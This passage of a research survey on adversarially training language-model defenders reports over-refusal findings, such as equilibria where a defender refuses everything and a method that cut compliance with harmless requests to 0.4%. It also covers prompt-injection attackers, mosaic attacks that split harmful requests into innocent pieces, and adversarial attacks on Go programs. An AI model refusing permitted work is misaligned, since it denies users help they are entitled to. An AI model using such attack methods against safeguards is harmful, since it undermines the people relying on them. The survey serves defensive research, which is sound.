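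The same researchers tested strength and variety more directly in a second system, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Against the untrained Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the 560 training cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and collected 4,282. The team then trained defenders on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating good responses, and tested them with one prepared attack and two adaptive searches not used in training. The table gives the highest success rate among the three, in per cent. Its last column is for the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

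| Defender's model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Training against PISmith, the stronger attacker, produced the less robust defender in three of the four rows. Each rate comes from 40 cases, so a single case changes a rate by 2.5 points, and only the gap in the first row is large. The table shows that a higher attack success rate in training does not guarantee a better defender, but it does not show that a higher rate usually produces a worse one.

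PIPETTE-Red uses nearly the same variety bonus as RETA but gives it only when the attack succeeds, so the attacker cannot get it with unusual nonsense. The program also keeps earlier strategies when it updates its list. Otherwise, the attacker could drop a strategy, wait until it was off the list, and get the bonus for it again. Double oracle keeps old opponents for the same reason, but it stores the attackers themselves, while PIPETTE stores descriptions of strategies.

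PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the most robust defender in every row. They also formed the largest collections, so quantity may explain part of the gain. On the Qwen model, though, PIPETTE-Red and PISmith had collections of similar size and were about equally strong, breaking 70.5% and 68.8% of training cases. The defender trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks still had lower rates than the one trained on PISmith's, at 20.0% versus 47.5% in the first row and 2.5% versus 12.5% in the second. This is the best evidence so far that variety matters as well as strength.

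PIPETTE's final defender adds a reward for individual tokens to the reasoning checks that RETA uses. In training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The program can therefore compute how likely each token $y$ in the defender's response would have been if the prompt had told the model to ignore the injection ($z^+$) or to obey it ($z^-$):

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid z^+)}{\pi(y \mid z^-)}.$$

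Here $\pi$ is the defender, and both probabilities also depend on the conversation so far. The defender is rewarded for tokens that fit the safe instruction better than the unsafe one. A single score for the whole task does not show which step went wrong, and a defender trained on it may learn to give up whenever a text looks suspicious. The Qwen model completed 61.9% of clean tasks before training. After training with the same attack collection, it completed 59.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.0% with token rewards.

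The next table shows how the complete system performs against two adaptive searches, each with up to about 250 attempts per case. TAP explores a tree of rewritten attacks and drops the weak branches. SecOPD is another defence that trains the model itself. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to rank instructions by their source.

| Model | Defence | TAP (%) | Genetic search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 |
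| | MetaSecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 |

These searches were probably weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, and its genetic search broke MetaSecAlign in 12.5% of cases, whereas the search that Nasr and colleagues ran broke it in 96%. The two tests used different cases and possibly different model sizes, but the gap is too large to ignore. He and colleagues also expect that a larger budget might raise PIPETTE's rates.

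### Computation and model size

If coverage decides robustness, developers will want to know how much coverage they can get from more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how robustness changes with model size and computation on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but each example took more computation to process, so they gained less robustness per unit of computation.

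The study also plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic scales, keeping the attack success rate constant. A slope of 1 means that if both sides double their computation, the success rate stays the same. The slopes were below 1 for every model size. With a slope of one half, for instance, the attacker needs only twice as much computation to offset a fourfold increase by the defender. Larger models and more training did increase the computation an attacker needed, and the study concludes that defenders might therefore gain the advantage in the long run.

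Those were classifiers, and agents may behave differently. In the PIPETTE results, which give a rough update for 2026, the undefended Qwen (27 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 billion) models were far easier to attack than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One possible reason is that an agent has to be competent to carry out an attacker's task. Under the genetic search, the undefended Llama model finished the user's own task in only 32.5% of cases, compared with 97.5% for the Qwen model. These models come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Still, it gives no reason to expect a larger model to resist injections without training.

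### The trouble with a frozen target

Researchers who favour co-training object to this approach, as they do to MART, because attacks gathered against a frozen model become outdated once the defender changes. Suppose training on a varied set of attacks turns d1 into the generalist d4, which lets each known attack through 40% of the time. The training also makes the defender vulnerable to a new attack, a5, which never works against d1 but works 80% of the time against d4. A search against d1 won't store a5, however much it rewards variety. An attacker that keeps training as the defender changes would at least have a chance to find it.

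Nasr and colleagues partly support this objection. They point out that in image recognition, only training that keeps attacking the current network, like Mądry and colleagues', gave meaningful robustness. Even that robustness covered only the types of change the attack search could make. Among language models, GPT-Red's defender became more robust when trained against a learning attacker than against attackers that did not learn, and AgentSafeEvo's defender was more robust when its attacker kept learning.

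None of the three studies of fixed attack sets tested the objection directly. Nasr and colleagues broke finished defences, but their results do not show whether the training attacks were too narrow from the start or became outdated as the model changed. The RETA and PIPETTE tests come closer because their searches adapted to the finished defender and could have found a weakness that training had created. In the RETA tests, three of the six attacks trained a new attacker against that defender, with only 80 to 260 queries per case. The highest attack success rate was 7.5% in the RETA tests and 10% in the PIPETTE tests, so any new weakness was hard for these attackers to find.

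He and colleagues did not gather a second set of attacks against either hardened defender or compare either system with co-training. In the PIPETTE paper, they accept that a single pass cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after hardening. They also doubt that the attacker would start learning in a second pass, since it might succeed too rarely, as may have happened to CoER's attacker. But the genetic search succeeded in four of the 40 cases against the hardened GPT-OSS model, and a second pass could start by training the attacker to imitate such successes.

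## Does training against the latest attack go in cycles?

A developer who gathers new attacks after every round of hardening needs to know whether the next round will undo the last one. An old attack can start working again for two reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Cycling occurs when the best defence against the newest attack is necessarily weak against an older one. In the table of three defences and three attacks, d2 is the best reply to a2 but lets through a1, which d1 had stopped. Forgetting is the loss of an old defence that the learner could have kept without doing worse against the new attack. Suppose the table had another defence, d5, that holds both a1 and a2 to 10%. Against a2 alone, d2 and d5 are equally good, so training only on a2 does not favour d5. Neural networks are prone to forgetting because every update changes parameters that earlier skills also use.

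With either failure, old attacks will work again against newer defenders. To tell the two apart, a developer can train one defender on the old and new attacks together. If the problem was forgetting, that defender will stop each attack about as well as a specialist would. If it was cycling, the defender will have to give up some protection against the newest attack, and the best answer is a compromise such as d4 or a random mixture of specialists. In Cadet and colleagues' contest over a shared resource, training on all five attackers together, with well-chosen weights, avoided much of the weakness caused by training on them one after another, which points to forgetting.

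Training may also avoid both cycling and forgetting. Each new defender may stop every earlier attack while the attacker keeps finding new ones, as in Zhang and Sandholm's game of picking the larger number. Training against stored attackers then takes time without improving the defender, so keeping past opponents helps only if one of these failures occurs. A population can also add variety, as GPT-Red's many defenders do for its attacker, but that doesn't require past opponents.

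The most direct evidence would be a table showing how every saved defender performs against every saved attacker. If each defender beats all earlier attackers, the game is transitive along that stretch of training, meaning that a player who can beat the newest opponent can also beat the older ones, unlike in rock-paper-scissors.

### A linear classifier that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses can cycle forever, even when the defender is a linear classifier.

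In their model, every example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and many numerical features. Feature $i$ has the average value $y\mu_i$, so it leans towards the label, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and guesses the label from the sign of the sum. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker tries to raise the following quantity and the defender tries to lower it:

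$$U(\delta, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $x$ the features, $\delta$ the attacker's shifts, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. The first term is zero when the classifier is right by a large enough margin. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average association with the label.

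The attacker's best response is to push each feature as far as possible against its weight, so that $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Suppose a feature has $\mu_i = 0.01$, the attacker has $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. For examples labeled +1, the attack moves the feature's average from 0.01 to −0.01, so a defender that retrains on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then pushes in the opposite direction, the average becomes 0.03 instead of −0.01, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

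The game does have an equilibrium. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its own average, so that the feature carries no information, and the defender gives it zero weight. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, so the defender needs only a pure strategy. Alternating training doesn't reach the equilibrium because the attacker always uses the full budget against the current weights. This shifts the feature too far and makes it informative again, with the opposite sign. Even a defender that started at the equilibrium could drift away. When a feature has zero weight, the attacker gains nothing by shifting it, and if the attacker doesn't shift it, the next classifier will start using it.

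Storing past attacks would help in this example. If the defender trained on both shifts, with the first appearing three times as often as the second, the feature's average would be 0.75 × (−0.01) + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0, and the best weight would be zero, the same as at the equilibrium. This calculation is not from the paper, in which the attacker always responds to the latest classifier.

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with a direct method that puts the formula for the attacker's best response into the training objective, so the classifier accounts for the attacker's reply as it learns. Their artificial data had 2,000 weak features with an average of 0.01 and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier that was right on every unattacked example and wrong on every attacked one. The direct method was right 70% of the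 time with or without an attack, the most the strong feature allows. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the direct method reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth round, compared with about 20% for alternating training.

When the defender took one small step between attacks, the two methods were about equally robust on the handwritten digits. A second step lowered alternating training's accuracy under attack by 10 points, and a third by almost 20. This supports co-training in small steps, since the instability here came from letting the defender adapt too completely to each attack. However, the evidence comes from a linear classifier on an easy task, and the proofs assume that both sides find exact best responses, which neural networks do not.

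### Training partners in simulated games

Self-play also trains against the latest opponent, which is the learner itself. In theory it can cycle in games like rock-paper-scissors, or stop at a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve through small changes although a better strategy exists. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe attacks by Gleave and co-workers in 2020 on self-play policies in simulated robotics. An attacker could beat its victim after training for only 3% as long, sometimes by falling over and curling up when its task was to block the victim's way. Fine-tuning the victim against this attacker protected it against that attacker but not against the next one trained in the same way. The victim also became worse against its ordinary opponent, which looks like forgetting.

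Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victims had met too few kinds of opponent. They trained a protagonist against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters. Training alternated between updating the opponents against a frozen protagonist and updating the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Because the opponents trained at the same time as the protagonist, the experiment tests whether more opponents help, not whether older ones do. To measure robustness, they froze the finished protagonist and counted how many steps a new attacker needed to outperform it.

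One game was a zero-sum version of laser tag, in which a player who is hit loses a point. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat victims that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Training victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally raised the number of steps attackers needed, although the results were noisy, and a population of 80 almost doubled it. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play. With more training, attackers also beat the population-trained victims on average, whereas their results against the self-play victims got worse after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacker training was unstable against the self-play victims. If so, those victims might look robust because the attacker learned badly.

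The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the real target. Each player tries to be closer to it than the other. Attackers beat self-play victims only after the researchers added a channel of 50 meaningless signals. Victims that trained against two, four, eight or sixteen opponents were about equally robust, and attackers needed at least as many training steps as the victims had. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a handful of high-level strategies, and that the number of opponents a defender needs depends more on the number of strategies than on the size of the game. There are many more kinds of attack on language models than strategies in Simple Push, so training against two opponents would probably not be enough.

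AlphaStar, which Vinyals and co-workers at DeepMind built in 2019, has the best-known training population and reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its league kept frozen past players as opponents for the current ones, which guards against cycling and forgetting because strategies that once worked stay in the training mixture. The league also trained dedicated exploiters to find weaknesses in the current players, including through attacks that nobody in the league had used yet. The Grandmaster ranking shows strength against human players, few of whom could practise against one frozen version for long. It is weak evidence of robustness, since Go programs stronger than any human have turned out to be easy to exploit.

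### Repeated attacks on Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo that they could query but not inspect. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (without looking ahead). Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The team then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

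A second attacker, which trained against the patched program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo often expected to win until one move before the capture. This attacker won every game against KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that the team estimates is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, it still won 72%. (The usual name, cyclic attack, refers to the ring of stones and has nothing to do with cycles in training.)

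Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so Go contains rock-paper-scissors relationships even among very strong programs. This is evidence against the spinning-top picture that Ma and colleagues apply to red-teaming, in which such relationships become rare at the highest skill levels.

A game can contain such relationships without training cycling through them. Wang and colleagues tested attackers from different stages on three saved versions of KataGo. An attack that worked on the final version also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on the oldest. An early attack that worked against the oldest version did not work on the other two. KataGo's weaknesses had changed as it learned, but the old one had not come back.

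After Wang and colleagues published the attack, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. The attacker's win rate fell steadily, and the attacker lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as before, until it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when KataGo examined 100,000. The retrained attacker still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

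Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn, and a newly trained Go program. The new program used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. The original ring attack had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo.

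| Defence | Original attack's win rate (%) | Newly trained attack's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 0 | 92 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | low single digits | 90 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5 | 78 |

The programs searched to different depths in these tests, so the rows are not directly comparable. But in each row, the defence stopped the existing attack and lost to a new one. The new attack in the first row needed only 8% as much computation as the defence had used. Another attacker, which does not use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. After the developers added these attacks to KataGo's training, the team trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the updated program at 65,536 positions per move.

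The nine-round experiment comes closest to a direct test for cycles. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the newest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. Tseng and colleagues tested every defender against every attacker. With at least 16 positions of search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained on and all earlier ones. Each attacker also beat the earlier defenders, so the game was close to transitive along this line of training.

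Tseng and colleagues explain that KataGo learns from a large window of recent games, which still contained games from all earlier rounds, so the defenders kept training on old attacks even though they played only the newest attacker. The result therefore does not show that a defender would remember old attacks without this rehearsal. The attackers' data from one round dropped out of their window during the next, yet they could still beat old defenders, so they kept that skill without rehearsal.

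The last defender succeeded against every earlier attacker but was still vulnerable to new ones. The team trained a new attacker against it, starting from an early version that had never played the intermediate defenders. This attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computation and won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096, so the nine rounds had made the defender harder to beat at deeper search. The last attacker in the series, which used 26% of the defender's computation, won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

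These losses happened because the defender learned to handle each variation of the ring attack without learning the general idea, not because of cycling or forgetting. It still beat the old attacks, and the successful new ones were mostly variations on the same ring that look much alike to a human player. Keeping more past attackers would probably have changed little, because the defender was already rehearsing their games. Tseng and colleagues instead recommend training against a larger and more varied collection of attacks. That requires faster ways to find attacks, since finding them took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggest that PSRO might discover the ring attack by itself, but did not test this.

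### Old attacks on newer language models

Few language-model studies test every saved attacker against every saved defender, but several teams have tested some of the pairings. The clearest sign of old attacks regaining success comes from CoER. Early in training, its stored attackers did slightly better than the newest one against the current defender, but later they did clearly worse.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) also reports a late setback for META-SEA, a method that trains an agent to resist manipulation while the tasks and the attacker evolve. The attack success rate was lowest after the fifth iteration, at 40.0%, and rose to 45.0% by the seventh. The agent also checked suspicious claims less often, with coverage falling from 25.2% to 20.4%. This could be forgetting, but it could easily be noise. The attack success rates in this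 comparison are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so the five-point rise would be two cases.

Other results show steady gains. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's success rate fell with every OpenAI release, and that only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections (attacks placed in the user's own message) now work on GPT-5.6 Sol. An older attack, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, also remains ineffective. A mostly transitive game would produce these results, as well as the steady improvement of GPT-Red's own checkpoints. But successive releases differ in many other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of training against the latest opponent.

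*Reflections and Fragments* takes defenders saved during self-play and tests them against the attacker as it was before training. On two sets of harmful requests, the reduction in successful attacks was statistically significant at all three Qwen checkpoints and at five of the six Gemma checkpoints, so the defenders mostly kept their advantage over their original opponent. The Qwen attacker hardly improved, though, with significant gains at one of three checkpoints on one set and at none on the other. The Qwen defender therefore had little new to learn that could have displaced its old skills. The Gemma result is more informative because that attacker improved significantly at every checkpoint.

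*EvoDefense* (2026) ran the same attack methods against a self-revising defence after one, two, five and ten rounds of revision. PAIR's success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 8.1% after the first round to 2.8% after the second, and GCG's fell from 2.5% to 0.9%. In later rounds, the rates rose and fell only slightly. A defence that cycled would probably have shown larger swings, but these rates were already close to zero and the attack methods did not learn between rounds.

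Liu and colleagues take the steady improvement of their self-play defender as evidence that it learned to stop attacks that had once beaten it. They also found that the trained attacker's prompts were far less probable under the untrained attacker, so the attacker had evidently moved on to new kinds of prompt. If the game went in cycles, the attacker would eventually return to old kinds, but comparing it only with the starting model cannot show whether later versions repeated one another.

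Stored experience helps some defences. EvoSafety, the system in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), uses a memory of past cases to write a safety instruction in front of each prompt. Without the memory, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 20.6% on the smallest of three protected models, from 2.4% to 7.9% on the middle one, and from 3.8% to 9.9% on the largest. This suggests that a defence can keep old lessons outside the model's parameters, where later training cannot overwrite them. It does not show that the defence would forget, because the test removed information that the system relies on.

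Rehearsal may also explain why old attacks seldom return in these experiments. In CoER, 10% of the attacked tasks always used fixed templates, whether or not Zhang and colleagues kept frozen past opponents. The templates succeeded 13.1% of the time against the untrained model, 4.6% against the defender co-trained without past opponents, and 4.4% against the one co-trained with them. This small, constant share of old attacks was enough to maintain the defence against them, so keeping past opponents added almost nothing on this test.

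The evidence from language models and Go therefore suggests a mostly transitive game, in which old attacks are a minor threat as long as training includes some of them. If so, giving every past attacker equal weight, as ARLAS does, is wasteful in a long training run. A developer could instead periodically test the current defender against a sample of old attacks and give more weight only to those that have started to work again.

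## What does an equilibrium of the red-teaming game guarantee?

Liu and colleagues prove that if training settled at a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every prompt safely, including prompts that nobody has thought of yet. The proof is only a few lines long, so its assumptions are easy to see.

### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

The attacker sends a prompt $x$, the defender replies with an answer $y$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximize this score and the attacker tries to minimize it. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt.

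1. Suppose the two players are at an equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$.
2. The attacker could send $x_0$ every time and hold the defender to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by changing strategy, so its present strategy must already hold the defender to −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything and score 0 against any attacker.
4. Since 0 is better than −1, the defender would gain by changing, so this was not an equilibrium.

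The attacker may never actually send $x_0$. It is enough that it could.

The argument assumes that the defender gives a fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose $x_0$ is a harmless request for which a safe, helpful answer scores 1 and an unsafe answer scores −1. If the defender gives each answer half the time, it averages 0 on $x_0$. If it also averages 0 on the harmful prompts the attacker already uses, the attacker gains nothing by switching to $x_0$. This can therefore be a Nash equilibrium even though half of the defender's replies to $x_0$ are unsafe. The theorem still holds for prompts on which no answer scores above 0, because any chance of an unsafe answer makes the average negative.

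*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards, and here every prompt opens one. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must have a best reply in all of them, including those the attacker never starts:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid x) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } x,$$

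where $\pi_D(\cdot \mid x)$ is the defender's distribution over answers to $x$ and $r_D$ is its reward. A defender can only randomise among answers that tie for the best score, since moving probability away from a worse answer would raise the average. Refusing scores at least 0, so every answer that the defender ever gives must score at least 0 too. The half-and-half reply to $x_0$ is ruled out because the helpful answer alone scores 1.

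This version also holds in games that are not zero-sum, because it uses only the defender's reward. In the Nash version, the attacker must gain when the defender answers $x_0$ unsafely, or it would have no reason to exploit the weakness.

Subgame perfection requires the defender to have a best reply to every prompt, but in training it learns only from the prompts it receives. *MAGIC* acknowledges that nobody can compute such an equilibrium exactly for a language model, and its alternating training only approximates one.

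### What the proof takes for granted

Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not promise that training will reach one. Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the same work, likewise says that if the game converges, the defender is safe against whatever the adversary can find. With Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier, an equilibrium exists but alternating training never reaches it.

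Even at an equilibrium, "safe" means safe according to the judge. If the judge fails to flag some kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it. Liu and colleagues show that their gains do not depend on one judge, since classifiers not used in training also rated the trained models safer. That is good evidence about typical answers, but a guarantee for every prompt needs a judge that is right on every prompt.

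The attacker must also be able to send any prompt, or step 2 fails. In practice, the attacker is a language model that rewrites seed prompts, and it is very unlikely to produce many of the possible strings. By the end of training, Liu and colleagues' defender gave harmless answers in nearly 100% of its games, which they take as a sign that training was approaching the safe equilibrium. Yet their five trained models still failed between 21% and 54% of the time on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which come from outside the game. Coming close to beating its own attacker did not make the defender safe on every prompt.

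Finally, the defender must be able to play the strategy it switches to in step 3, which is to always refuse. A network can easily do this, but Liu and colleagues rule it out when they connect the theorem to their actual training. Their extra rewards, for format and for keeping the seed's intent, are not part of the zero-sum game, so they reinterpret these rewards as limits on which strategies each player may use. The limits on the defender include a rule against refusing harmless requests, so it can no longer always refuse. They say that the theorem applies unchanged, but the proof's step 3 is no longer available. The proof can be repaired by letting the defender switch to a strategy that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers the rest. This assumes that the network can tell the two apart, which is much of what the training was supposed to achieve.

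It may be impossible to tell a harmful request from a harmless one by looking at a single prompt. *Reflections and Fragments* studies mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. The same piece may come from a student in one conversation and complete a harmful recipe in another. A defender that sees only the current message has to treat both cases alike, so if it never lets an attack through, it must also refuse the student. Looking back over a fixed number of messages does not solve the problem in general, because the decisive piece may have come earlier. A theorem about single prompts therefore covers conversations only if "the prompt" means the whole conversation so far and the judge also scores the whole conversation.

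### Equilibria that refuse everything

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium, and so meets the theorem's condition. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts, for which no answer scores above 0. The defender cannot improve on refusing, and the attacker cannot gain by changing prompts, because refusals score 0 on every prompt. The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which refuses harmful prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others.

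Both equilibria have value 0, so the game's score does not show which one training has found. Small changes in the attacker's prompts do not help much either, since they can change the defender's best score only slightly, as La Malfa and colleagues show. For example, if 2% of the prompts were harmless and a good answer to each scored 1, the defender would gain just 0.02 by learning to answer them.

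The equilibrium disappears if refusing a harmless request lowers the defender's score, as it does in Self-RedTeam's training. The table compares the theorem's scores with the training scores, counting one point for safety and one for refusing correctly. Against each defender, the attacker can choose the column with the lower score.

| Defender | Theorem: harmful prompt | Theorem: harmless prompt | Theorem: worst case | Training: harmful prompt | Training: harmless prompt | Training: worst case |
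|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful prompts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Under the theorem's scores, refusing everything ties with the ideal defender. Under the training scores, the attacker would respond to constant refusal by sending harmless prompts, and the defender would then do better by answering them. The ideal defender is guaranteed a score of 2 on every prompt, so any equilibrium defender must be too, which requires refusing all harmful prompts and safely answering all harmless ones. La Malfa and colleagues' objection is therefore correct about the theorem but does not apply to Self-RedTeam's training game.

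Trained models can still refuse too many harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues trained the standard Llama model without private reasoning, it complied with only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the version with reasoning, although both had the same reward for answering. They also tested LLM-LAT, a method that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity. It removed nearly all harmful answers from the same Llama model, but compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

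Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame also makes constant refusal a losing strategy on harmless requests. But AdvGame is not zero-sum, so the Nash version of the safety theorem does not apply. The subgame-perfect version still does, provided the defender's reward is never higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one.

*Reflections and Fragments* instead separates the two goals. Among defenders that never fail on a harmful request, it looks for the one whose helpfulness to harmless users is highest in the worst case:

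$$\max_{\sigma_D}\; \min_{\omega \in \Omega_{\text{ben}}} \mathbb{E}\big[B(\tau,\omega)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\sigma_A} \Pr\big[\text{Fail}_{\omega}(\tau)\big] = 0 \;\text{ for every } \omega \in \Omega_{\text{mal}}.$$

Here $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$ are the defender's and attacker's strategies, $\tau$ is the whole conversation, $B$ measures helpfulness, and $\Omega_{\text{ben}}$ and $\Omega_{\text{mal}}$ are the sets of harmless and harmful aims a user may have. A defender that refuses everything satisfies the constraint but scores 0 on helpfulness, so any useful defender that also satisfies the constraint scores higher.

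The constraint is so strict that a defender that fails once in a million conversations and helps everyone else ranks below one that never fails but helps only 1% of harmless users. A developer could instead allow a small failure rate, but would then have to decide how many more harmless users the defender must help to justify one failure. The weights in a single combined reward set this same tradeoff.

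### One set of weights in both roles

The theorem also assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays the same. In Self-RedTeam, one network plays both roles, so an update that improves its attacks also changes how it defends.

La Malfa and colleagues examine what this does to training. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the shared model with parameters $\theta$. If each role learns only from the text it wrote, the two roles together push the parameters in the direction

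$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first gradient is the change in parameters that makes the defender's answer more likely, and the second is the change that makes the attacker's prompt more likely. When the defence succeeds, the score $r$ is positive, so the update makes the answer more likely and the prompt less likely. When the attack succeeds in producing an unsafe answer, $r$ is negative and the update does the reverse.

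When the attacker and defender share a network, their training updates can cancel. If better defence requires raising some parameter and better attack requires lowering it by the same amount, the parameter stays where it is. Training then seems to have converged, although either role could still improve if it had its own network. This point need not be a Nash equilibrium, so the safety theorem does not apply to it. La Malfa and colleagues call the result self-consistency, in which the model's attacks and answers come to fit each other and the attacker no longer puts real pressure on the defender.

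The argument shows that the two roles can interfere, but not how much. La Malfa and colleagues also calculate how a small step that improves the defender changes the attacker's expected reward, and they treat that change as a sign that the roles are coupled. In a zero-sum game, however, the attacker's reward falls whenever the defender improves, even if the two share no parameters. The interference would be damaging if it made the model worse at writing attacks, which takes an experiment to detect. A large network that receives different instructions in each role may keep the two skills mostly separate.

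### Separate adapters

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of added parameters that modifies the model's calculations. Training changes only the adapters, so one role's updates cannot overwrite the other's skills. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the largest adapters add about 250 million, or 1.8%. Using two full models, as *MAGIC* does, also keeps the roles separate but requires far more memory.

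La Malfa and colleagues compared the attackers by giving them 100 harmful requests to disguise and having GPT-5.4 judge whether the target's answers were of real help. They tested each attacker on the untrained model, then in cross-play, where each method's attacker faces the other method's defender. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Qwen models of two sizes.

| Attacker | Target | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
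|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Untrained model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate adapters | Untrained model | 35 | 24 |
| Shared weights | Defender with separate adapter | 6 | 6 |
| Separate adapters | Defender with shared weights | 17 | 18 |

The attackers with separate adapters were clearly stronger, as the self-consistency argument predicts. The cross-play rows alone can't establish whether their defenders were stronger too, because those rows change the attacker and the defender at once. Compared with the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the shared-weights defender cut the success rate of the attacker it faced by a quarter, from 24% to 18%, and the separate-adapter defender cut its opponent's by a third, from 9% to 6%. Most of the cross-play gap therefore comes from the attackers.

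Interference between the roles may not explain the whole difference between the attackers. According to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts, the smaller shared-weights attacker often wrote comments on how to improve the prompt instead of an attack. The separate-adapter attacks were also much longer, averaging 233 tokens at the smaller size, compared with 59 for the shared-weights attacks.

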